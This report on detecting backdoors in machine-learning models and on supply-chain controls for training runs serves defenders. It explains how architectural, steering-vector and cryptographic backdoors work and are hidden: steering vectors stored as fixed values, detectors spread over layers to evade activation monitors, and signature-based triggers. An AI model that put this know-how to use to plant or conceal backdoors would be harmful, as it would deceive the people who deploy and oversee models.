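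A second test is more relevant to backdoors that a compiler inserts, which may not appear in any source code. In *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Quesma hid backdoors in compiled network software, such as web servers, and asked models to locate them with tools like Ghidra. Quesma built the test with a specialist in analysing compiled programs, according to its *Introducing BinaryAudit*. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms on clean programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs.

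That difference in false alarms would matter more in practice than the three extra percentage points. If a company checked 1,000 programs, 10 of which had backdoors, each model would find about five at these rates. Gemini would also raise about 168 false alarms, which people would have to investigate. But the test had only 33 tasks, so GPT-5.2 Codex's actual false-alarm rate may well be above zero.

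Scores in Quesma's test rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, so all these figures probably understate what a reviewer could achieve with them.

### Following the input through the model

If the victim trains the model from scratch, a trigger detector can use only the raw input, the output scores or features from a frozen network. Langford and colleagues therefore recommend tracing where those values go and checking that nothing alters them before they reach the trainable layers.

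An engineer could automate this with a program that marks the input tensor and passes the mark through every operation without weights. A trainable layer removes the mark. In an ordinary image classifier, no tensor after the first convolution is marked. In the checkerboard backdoor, the image goes through exponentials and averages but no trainable layer, so the detector's output is still marked when the model adds it to the learned features. The program would report that addition.

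Some legitimate models would also fail this check. A network that removes noise from photographs may estimate the noise and subtract it from the original picture, so the raw input goes directly to the output. Some language models use token numbers to work out which positions are padding, then pass that information to every layer. An engineer would have to review and approve each case.

More seriously, the check can miss a detector when the attacker supplies trained weights along with the definition, because the attacker then knows what every hidden layer will compute and can put the detector anywhere. For example, the detector that Küchler and colleagues built for Gemma reads values from an attention layer, where the mark would already be lost. Tracing the raw input is therefore much more useful for a model that the victim will train from scratch than for one supplied with trained weights.

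### Inspecting the compiled graph

Langford and colleagues consider the computation graph one of the easiest places to spot a branch that leaves the main path and rejoins it. They advise checking the graph after the compiler has optimised it, because a compiler can add operations too. Ignoring the names and layout of the source code also helps, because an attacker can choose them to look harmless.

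Whether a user can see an architectural backdoor depends partly on the viewing program. Torchviz, a popular tool, shows only components with trainable parameters, so it does not show most architectural backdoors. Briglia and colleagues stored their steering vector in the model file as a fixed value rather than a trainable one, which keeps it off the list of parameters that a user might inspect.

Even a complete picture of a model's graph can be hard to interpret. Part of the graph of YOLOv5, a clean model that finds objects in images, looks much like a backdoor. A small addition, such as the one Küchler and colleagues made to Gemma, is easy to overlook among thousands of operations. An attacker can also use existing software to scramble a graph's structure without changing its results.

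Childress and colleagues report that inspection may find an obvious branch but often misses a detector whose parts are spread over several layers. They also note that the standard collections of test models mostly contain backdoors learned from data or written into weights. This makes it hard to say how often graph inspection succeeds.

### Flagging chains of operations without weights

Detectors that survive retraining consist of operations without weights, usually several in a row. Far too many combinations of these operations form logic gates for a scanner to search for each one, and the number grows exponentially as operations are added. Langford and colleagues suggest prohibiting all long chains of such operations, except those on an approved list.

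The exceptions would have to include some very common functions. GPT-2, for example, uses a version of the GELU activation function that a computation graph may store as eight separate steps:

0.5·x·(1 + tanh(0.798·(x + 0.0447·x³)))

The steering backdoor's detector needs only about six operations: two subtractions, an absolute value, a multiplication, a sigmoid and a maximum. A length limit that allowed GELU would therefore also allow the detector. The scanner would have to recognise GELU exactly, including its constants, and report anything else. This is practical for a company that uses a few standard designs, but it would produce many false alarms on a public hub full of experimental models.

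### Bounding what each component can output

Another check calculates the largest and smallest values that each component could produce. In the checkerboard detector, every pixel is between −1 and 1, so each of the two averages is between 0 and about 224, and their product can't exceed about 50,000. The checkerboard itself gives about a quarter of that. Both numbers are far larger than the features a normal image classifier produces. An engineer could investigate the component or limit its output to a normal range.

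Logic-gate backdoors easily pass this check because their detectors return only 0 or 1. A backdoor can also cause damage by multiplying the model's scores by zero, which is within any sensible range.

The limits also become loose in trainable layers. Suppose a layer adds up 1,000 inputs, each between −1 and 1, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Its output could reach 100, but only if every input were 1 or −1 and matched the sign of its weight. Typical outputs would be around 2. After several such layers, the calculated range is so wide that it excludes almost nothing.

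### Adding trainable layers around the model

Langford and colleagues also tested a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. Their "weight sandbox" puts one small trainable layer before the model and another after it. For images, the first layer mixes each pixel's colour values using learned weights, so the backdoor's detector no longer receives the numbers its author expected.

Suppose a detector needs a value of exactly 1, and the new layer multiplies each value by 0.7 and adds 0.1. The trigger's 1 becomes 0.8, and the AND gate returns 0. To produce a 1 after the new layer, the attacker would have to supply about 1.29, which is brighter than any pixel can be. But if the detector first converts everything above 0.5 to 1, the 0.8 becomes 1 and the trigger still works.

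The paper says the sandbox disrupted its backdoors and preserved accuracy, but elsewhere says the sandbox only partially disabled them and slightly lowered accuracy. It gives no figures. The malicious code remains in the model, and another input might activate it. The method is less suitable for language models, because a detector can read the token numbers before any trainable layer changes them.

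### Monitoring activations

Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that looks for a backdoor in use. In their models, the hidden representations of neighbouring layers normally point in similar directions, and a steering vector disturbs this pattern. The monitor measures the angle between two representations a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. For example, if one layer produces (3, 1) and the next produces (3, 2), their similarity is 0.96. If a backdoor adds (−4, 0) to the second representation, it becomes (−1, 2) and the similarity falls to −0.14.

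The monitor passes these similarities for all the layers to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. The forest repeatedly picks one of the measurements at random and splits the examples at a random value. Unusual examples end up alone after fewer splits. If four requests have similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 and a fifth has −0.14, one random split isolates the fifth 97% of the time.

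The researchers trained the forest only on clean requests, since a defender wouldn't know the trigger. They used other clean requests to decide how unusual a request must be to raise an alarm. After an alarm, another step identifies the word that contributed most to it.

| Result | BLIP, image retrieval | Qwen3-VL, forced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measurements per request | 12 | 108 |
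| Triggered requests detected | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 100% (500 of 500) |
| False alarms on clean requests | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger correctly identified | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alarm stopped after removing or correcting that word | 87.8% | 98.2% |

These are good results for a method that needs no access to the source code or knowledge of the trigger. A busy service would still struggle with the false alarms, because a million clean requests a day would produce 26,000 at the lower rate and 99,300 at the higher one.

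The trigger may also have made detection easier. In the BLIP test, it was a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, which could produce unusual representations even in a model without a backdoor. Running the same triggered text through a clean model would show how much of the signal comes from the steering vector.

The monitor can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses it. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the monitor could spread the steering over several layers to keep each change small. The monitor would also miss a backdoor that alters only the final scores, because the hidden representations would be unchanged.

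### What testing a model can never reveal

Better tests cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester will find by submitting inputs and reading the answers. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on them.

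The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers advice on changing a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model always approves them.

A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input numbers into n groups and writes a secret list specifying whether each group should contain an odd or even number of positive values. Suppose the list is odd, even, odd, and the input is (2, 5), (−1, 4), (−3, 6). The groups contain two, one and one positive values, so the first two groups don't match the list. Changing 2 to −2 and 4 to −4 makes all three match, and the backdoor activates. The sign of one more number determines which answer the model gives.

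A random input matches a list of three groups one time in eight. With 2,048 groups, the chance is about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶, so random testing is hopeless. But anyone who reads the code will find the secret list and can use the backdoor too.

Digital signatures remove this weakness. A signature scheme has two keys: a secret key sk, which creates signatures, and a public key vk, which only checks them. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by a possible signature z, and changes the classifier h to this:

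h̃(m, z) = the attacker's answer, if z is a valid signature of m under vk

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs m with sk and replaces z with the signature. The input must have enough unimportant digits to hold a signature.

The proof works by contradiction. The two classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, which the proof assumes is impossible. Even a tester who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

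*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. Its main drawback is the extra computation needed to check signatures. The proof covers only the model's answers, so a tester who also measured response times might notice the delay.

### When reading the code helps

A reviewer who can see the code might notice the backdoor, because a loan classifier has no obvious reason to check digital signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking routine, and they acknowledge that someone with the model might discover it. The reviewer could then remove the routine or reject the model. But without the secret key, even a reviewer with the complete code couldn't produce a single input that activates the backdoor, and so couldn't demonstrate the harm to a sceptical colleague. With the checksum version or a logic-gate detector, a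 reviewer could find the trigger in the code.

An attacker might try to make the routine less conspicuous by building it from neural network layers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit in a four-layer network, but they don't prove that a reviewer would fail to recognise the checks. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors into language models this way. Nobody can efficiently find the trigger, even with all the weights, but there is no proof that the backdoor itself can't be detected.

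For some models, seeing everything doesn't help. These are the models with a frozen layer of random weights, which Goldwasser and colleagues backdoored through the random number generator. One such model makes its decision by adding up cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

The vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses the vectors so that adding one secret vector to the input changes every gᵢ·x by about a whole number plus a half, which reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if two terms are 0.8 and −0.6, their sum is 0.2 and the model approves the loan. After the change, the terms are −0.8 and 0.6, their sum is −0.2, and the model refuses the loan.

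*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a reviewer may examine every weight of this model and all its training data. Even then, the proof rules out any efficient method of distinguishing the model from one without a backdoor, provided certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

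The cosine backdoor has two practical weaknesses. The secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the vector and use the backdoor themselves. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that people without the secret can efficiently find changes that fool the model at least as well, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage even though it is impossible to detect.

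Researchers have tried to extend the result to more realistic models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adapts the sparse PCA method to trained image classifiers with many layers. It also describes earlier work by Kalavasis and colleagues, who hid backdoors in neural networks and language models using program obfuscation, a cryptographic way of making code unreadable while it still runs. Obfuscation of this strength is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in that work, models without a backdoor must also contain obfuscated code, because otherwise the obfuscated code would reveal which models have one. A company could avoid this risk by refusing any model with code that nobody can read.

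Fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor that a reviewer can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. As a defense, they suggest adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This would usually stop the trigger from working, because changing a single digit normally invalidates its signature. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a signature that survives it, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

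## Controlling which code enters a training run

A team can't read every package in a training run, so it also needs controls on what gets installed and what the installed code can reach. Most of these controls verify one narrow fact, such as that a file has not changed since someone approved it, and don't show that the approved code is harmless.

### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning means naming an exact version of a package instead of accepting the newest one. A version number alone does not fully control which code is installed, because one PyPI release can contain several files for different kinds of machine, and someone with a stolen publishing token could add another file to an old release. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a rule that blocks such additions once a release is 14 days old. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method, and advises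 users not to rely on the new rule yet.

A hash is a stronger pin. The SHA-256 function turns any file into 64 hexadecimal digits, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different result. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash check has four steps:

1. A developer chooses the packages, and a tool such as uv writes a lock file with the version and hash of each one, including dependencies.
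2. On the training machine, the installer downloads a file and computes its hash.
3. The installer compares the result with the lock file.
4. If a single digit differs, it refuses to install the file.

Python's installer, pip, has a mode that checks packages against recorded hashes and rejects any dependency without one. PyPI points out that `pip freeze` isn't enough because it records only names and versions. After the March attack on LiteLLM, the machine learning company Comet audited its own code. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that repositories with lock files were fully protected, while those using plain `pip install` were vulnerable.

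The hash used to check a package has to come from a place the attacker could not write to. According to StepSecurity, LiteLLM 1.82.8 listed the malicious startup file in its own list of contents with a valid SHA-256 hash. A team that updated its lock file during the attack would also have recorded the malicious package's hash as correct.

Teams should pin build tools and model definitions too. The March attack on LiteLLM came through an unpinned copy of the Trivy scanner, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* notes that the build system did not verify a checksum either. It is safer to pin a model definition on GitHub to a commit hash than to a tag, because the owner can move a tag to different code.

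### Waiting before installing a new release

Malicious releases tend to go offline quickly, so a team can avoid many of them by refusing any release published in the last few days. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on the JavaScript package index npm and two on PyPI. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40.

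These are all attacks that somebody noticed. Waiting to install a release works because scanners and less cautious users examine it first, but they look mainly for password theft and suspicious connections. They could easily miss a small change to an optimiser, and then a week's delay would not help.

Pip and uv can now enforce a waiting period before installing new releases, and *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists similar settings in at least eight other tools. Dependabot, which proposes updates to GitHub projects, made three days its default in August 2026. Teams need to test that the setting works, because an old version of the JavaScript installer pnpm ignored it without a warning. Newer versions by default still accept a recent release if no older one meets the version requirements.

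The drawback is that security fixes arrive late. In September 2026, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described a LiteLLM flaw that let outsiders open sessions with an arbitrary token, and confirmed it on hundreds of servers reachable from the internet. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to patch LiteLLM immediately. Six days later, the newest LiteLLM release was malicious. That same week, pip, uv and conda all issued urgent updates because anyone could recover the private keys of eight certificates that the tools might trust, according to *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026).

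Any fixed rule would therefore have been wrong at least once that month. Dependabot and two other tools lift the wait when someone publishes a security advisory about the version in use. Pip and uv users can override it for a single package. The exception should depend on an advisory from an independent source, since an attacker can write "security fix" in the release notes.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. LiteLLM now releases fixes for the most severe flaws to users of its private registry before making them public, which shortens the period of heightened risk for those users only.

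### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a package index that a team runs itself and fills with copies it has approved. If training machines can install only from the mirror, they cannot receive a malicious package that a stranger has uploaded to PyPI under an unclaimed name. Such a mirror would have stopped the torchtriton attack in 2022. But many mirrors automatically fetch any package they lack from PyPI, and a mirror set up that way would have served the malicious package.

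Installing from a mirror shows only that a package came from the team's own store, and attackers can target the mirror itself. In November 2026, Debian fixed a flaw in APT, its package installer, that let a malicious mirror replace a package after APT had verified it (Nesbitt, 2026, *This Week in Package Management*). Machines that install from a mirror should still check each package against the hashes in the team's own lock file.

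### Trusted publishing and provenance

With trusted publishing, a project's maintainers tell PyPI which automated workflow may release its package. The workflow receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token for a thief to use months later. The drawback, as Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, is that the workflow's identity becomes the credential, so whoever controls the workflow can publish.

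PyPI can also store attestations, which are signed statements about a file. A publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. A build provenance attestation, in the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) format, links the file to a source commit, a build platform and the build instructions. PyPI verifies attestations at upload and rejects invalid ones (PyPI, 2024).

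Suppose a team wants an optimiser package called newopt, an invented name. It could check provenance like this:

1. Download the file without installing it, and compute its hash.
2. Fetch the attestation for that exact file from PyPI.
3. Verify the signature and its certificate, which names the workflow that signed.
4. Confirm that the hash in the attestation matches the one from the first step.
5. Compare the repository and workflow with those in newopt's official documentation.
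6. If there is build provenance, compare its commit with the one the team reviewed.

Skipping the fifth step would leave little protection. Santos-Grueiro tested a pnpm rule that only compares the strength of a release's evidence with that of earlier releases. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence, in most cases from their own repository.

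The rule also blocked legitimate software. A maintainer had published a security fix for semver, a widely used JavaScript package, by hand and without provenance. Blocking that fix caused 14 of the 16 failed installations among the 1,000 most popular npm packages.

Most published packages still lack provenance attestations. PyPI (2025) counted them on 17% of that year's uploads. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) found them on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four public indexes, including PyPI. Active projects upload more often, which probably explains most of the difference.

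In November 2026, PyPI added a security page for each project that warns users when a release loses its provenance or comes from a changed source (PyPI, 2026). OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that the redesign followed interviews in which less experienced users often lacked the context to interpret such details. Relying on an AI coding assistant to check them may not help. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026), assistants verified an available attestation in 4 of 192 trials and a signed release in none of 192.

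### Why the October signature was valid

After the March attack, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommended trusted publishing as the one measure that eliminated the problem. LiteLLM adopted it, and Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* also lists signed Docker images and a separate repository for releases. The October attacker bypassed all of these measures by making the release repository fetch its package from a malicious repository.

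A signature check compares a file's hash and the signer's identity with what the user expects. Here the file had not changed since signing and the signer was LiteLLM's real pipeline, so the signature was correct. But it did not cover who had chosen where the pipeline got the code.

Build provenance might not have exposed the switch either. Solarin and colleagues found that provenance can record the commit that started a workflow instead of the source that went into the package. In October the workflow started in the official repository, but the code came from somewhere else. To detect the switch, a user would have needed a trustworthy record of everything the build downloaded.

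Other attackers have used official pipelines. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious Ultralytics releases in December 2024 had valid attestations, while a later batch uploaded with a stolen token had none. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions that came through the projects' own trusted publishers.

LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key since 15 November. There is no stored key to steal, but an attacker who hijacked the release pipeline could still sign releases.

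### Rebuilding packages from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets an identical file. A team can then rebuild a package from the public source and compare it with the published one. This comparison would very likely have exposed both LiteLLM attacks, since neither malicious package matched the project's reviewed code. It would not expose malicious code in the public source.

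Solarin and colleagues tried to automatically rebuild PyPI packages that had no attestations and compare the results with the published files. They could do this for 49.1% of the packages, and 64.6% of those matched, so the method confirmed about 32% overall. They ignored differences in things that don't run, such as dates and documentation.

A mismatch between a package and its rebuild is weak evidence of an attack, because the most common cause was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, one package was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files. Packages with compiled code matched far less often than pure Python ones. Frameworks consist largely of compiled kernels, so they are less likely to match, but a small optimiser written in Python is a good candidate for rebuilding.

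### Signed models and bills of materials

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list. Verification fails if someone later edits the weights, configuration or Python code. It does not detect a backdoor that was already present when the model was signed.

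A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX (since version 3.0) and CycloneDX (since 1.5), have fields for models and datasets as well as packages. A team that kept a bill of materials for every training run could have searched them for `lightning` 2.6.2 on 30 April 2026 and found within minutes the runs it needed to investigate. The inventory does not by itself keep faulty or malicious code out of a run, and it omits any component that the tool generating it fails to detect.

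### Which controls would have stopped the 2026 attacks

The table assumes that the team made its lock file before the attack and that the waiting period allows no exceptions.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | Lightning, April | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| One-day wait | Stops it; online for 2 hours 32 minutes | Stops it; flagged within 18 minutes | Stops it; online for 1 hour 44 minutes |
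| Comparing provenance with earlier releases | Misses it; earlier releases had none | Helps only if earlier releases had it | Misses it; the official pipeline published it |
| Rebuilding from the public source | Likely exposes it | Likely exposes it | Likely exposes it |
| No outside network access | Code runs but cannot send secrets out | Same | Same |

The two controls that take the least effort, lock files and a waiting period for new releases, did best. An existing lock file would also have stopped the attack on Xinference. But a lock file gives no protection when a project updates its packages, as every project eventually does. The waiting period covers those updates, which is a good reason to use both.

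### Limiting what installed code can do

Containment limits the damage if malicious code gets in. Training on many chips needs a fast network between the machines but rarely needs the internet, so engineers can copy in data and packages beforehand and block all outside connections during the run. This would have prevented the credential-stealing malware of 2026 from sending out the secrets it collected. Blocking the network does not stop malicious code from putting a backdoor in the weights, which leave the cluster when training ends.

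Short-lived credentials are less useful to thieves. If the Amazon logins stolen in October had expired after one hour, they would often have been useless by the time someone tested them, although malicious code can also use a credential immediately. Jensen and Wang say nobody had restricted the token that gave the October attacker control of LiteLLM's repositories to its task, and GitHub did not ask its holder for a second factor before sensitive changes.

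Teams should install and build packages on separate machines from the ones they use for training. The build machine needs internet access but not training data or cloud passwords. It produces a software image, and the training cluster accepts only images whose hash the team has approved.

### Two-person approval

Optimiser, loss and model code should have stricter rules than the rest of a project, because a one-line change there can ruin a run or plant a backdoor. It is sensible to require a second engineer's approval for every change to these files and to let the cluster run only approved commits. If the cluster also ran unapproved code, an insider could avoid review by editing the copy on the training machine.

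Such a rule fails when one attacker holds two engineers' tokens, as in the October attack. Approvals are harder to forge if they require a physical security key rather than a token. The account that can switch the rule off also needs protection, preferably by requiring two people to approve that change. The small studies of human reviewers suggest that even two honest reviewers will miss some malicious code.

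### Official guidance and law

Most official guidance is voluntary. The US standards institute NIST adapted its secure development framework to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The document recommends that developers track where a model's components came from and verify outside models before using them. In January 2026 the US government withdrew a rule that required software suppliers to declare that they followed NIST's general framework. Each federal agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers.

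The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It advises organisations to check the origin and integrity of models with hashes and signatures, and to inspect imported models in a separate secure zone before training or deployment. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which British and American agencies and their partners published in 2023, covers supply chains more generally.

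The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but only some of its duties apply so far. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to take due care in using third-party components, including open-source ones, and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. A bill of materials that meets only this minimum could omit a package like LiteLLM, which is often installed as a dependency of another package.

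The Act covers products, so it doesn't directly govern a company's private training scripts. It doesn't apply to volunteers who publish a package without commercial activity, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any other control described here.

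### Vetting a model definition and an optimiser

Suppose a team wants to train an image classifier using a model definition from GitHub and the fictional optimiser package newopt. The team could proceed as follows.

| Step | Threat it addresses | Threat left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take both names and addresses from the projects' official pages | Lookalike or unclaimed package names | Attackers may have compromised the real project |
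| 2. Choose releases at least seven days old, and search for security advisories | Malicious releases that others find quickly | Malicious code that nobody has noticed |
| 3. Download newopt without installing it, and check its provenance | Uploads with a stolen token, if the project normally has attestations | A hijacked release pipeline |
| 4. Rebuild newopt from the public source on an isolated machine and compare | Code added during building or publishing | Malicious code in the source |
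| 5. Have two people read both components and trace the raw input through the model definition | Obvious sabotage and trigger detectors | Well-hidden code |
| 6. Without network access, compare newopt's updates with its published equations and run the usual tests for silent faults | Wrong updates and frozen weights | Faults that start late in training, and dormant backdoors |
| 7. Save approved copies in the private mirror, with hashes for every dependency and a commit hash for the model definition | Later changes to either component | Mistakes in the original approval |
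| 8. Train from new random weights on the closed cluster with expiring credentials | Backdoors in downloaded weights, and theft of data or passwords | A backdoor in the model definition |
| 9. Repeat a random 1% of steps with a plain implementation of the same equations | An optimiser that misbehaves only occasionally | Tampering confined to a few steps |
| 10. Sign the model with its code and bill of materials, then test the compiled version | Changes after training, and large compiler errors | A compiler backdoor whose trigger nobody tests |

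The ninth step requires saved weights, optimiser state and batches for the chosen training steps, and a tolerance for rounding. Its value depends on how many training steps were tampered with. A 1% sample would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of including at least one altered step if newopt altered 200 of them, but only a 1% chance if it altered one.

If newopt is short enough to read in full, a small team could reasonably skip the rebuild and install the copy it has read. The team should still keep the hashes and the closed network, which take little effort. It has to repeat the checks for each new version of newopt, starting with the waiting period unless the new version fixes a flaw that affects the team.
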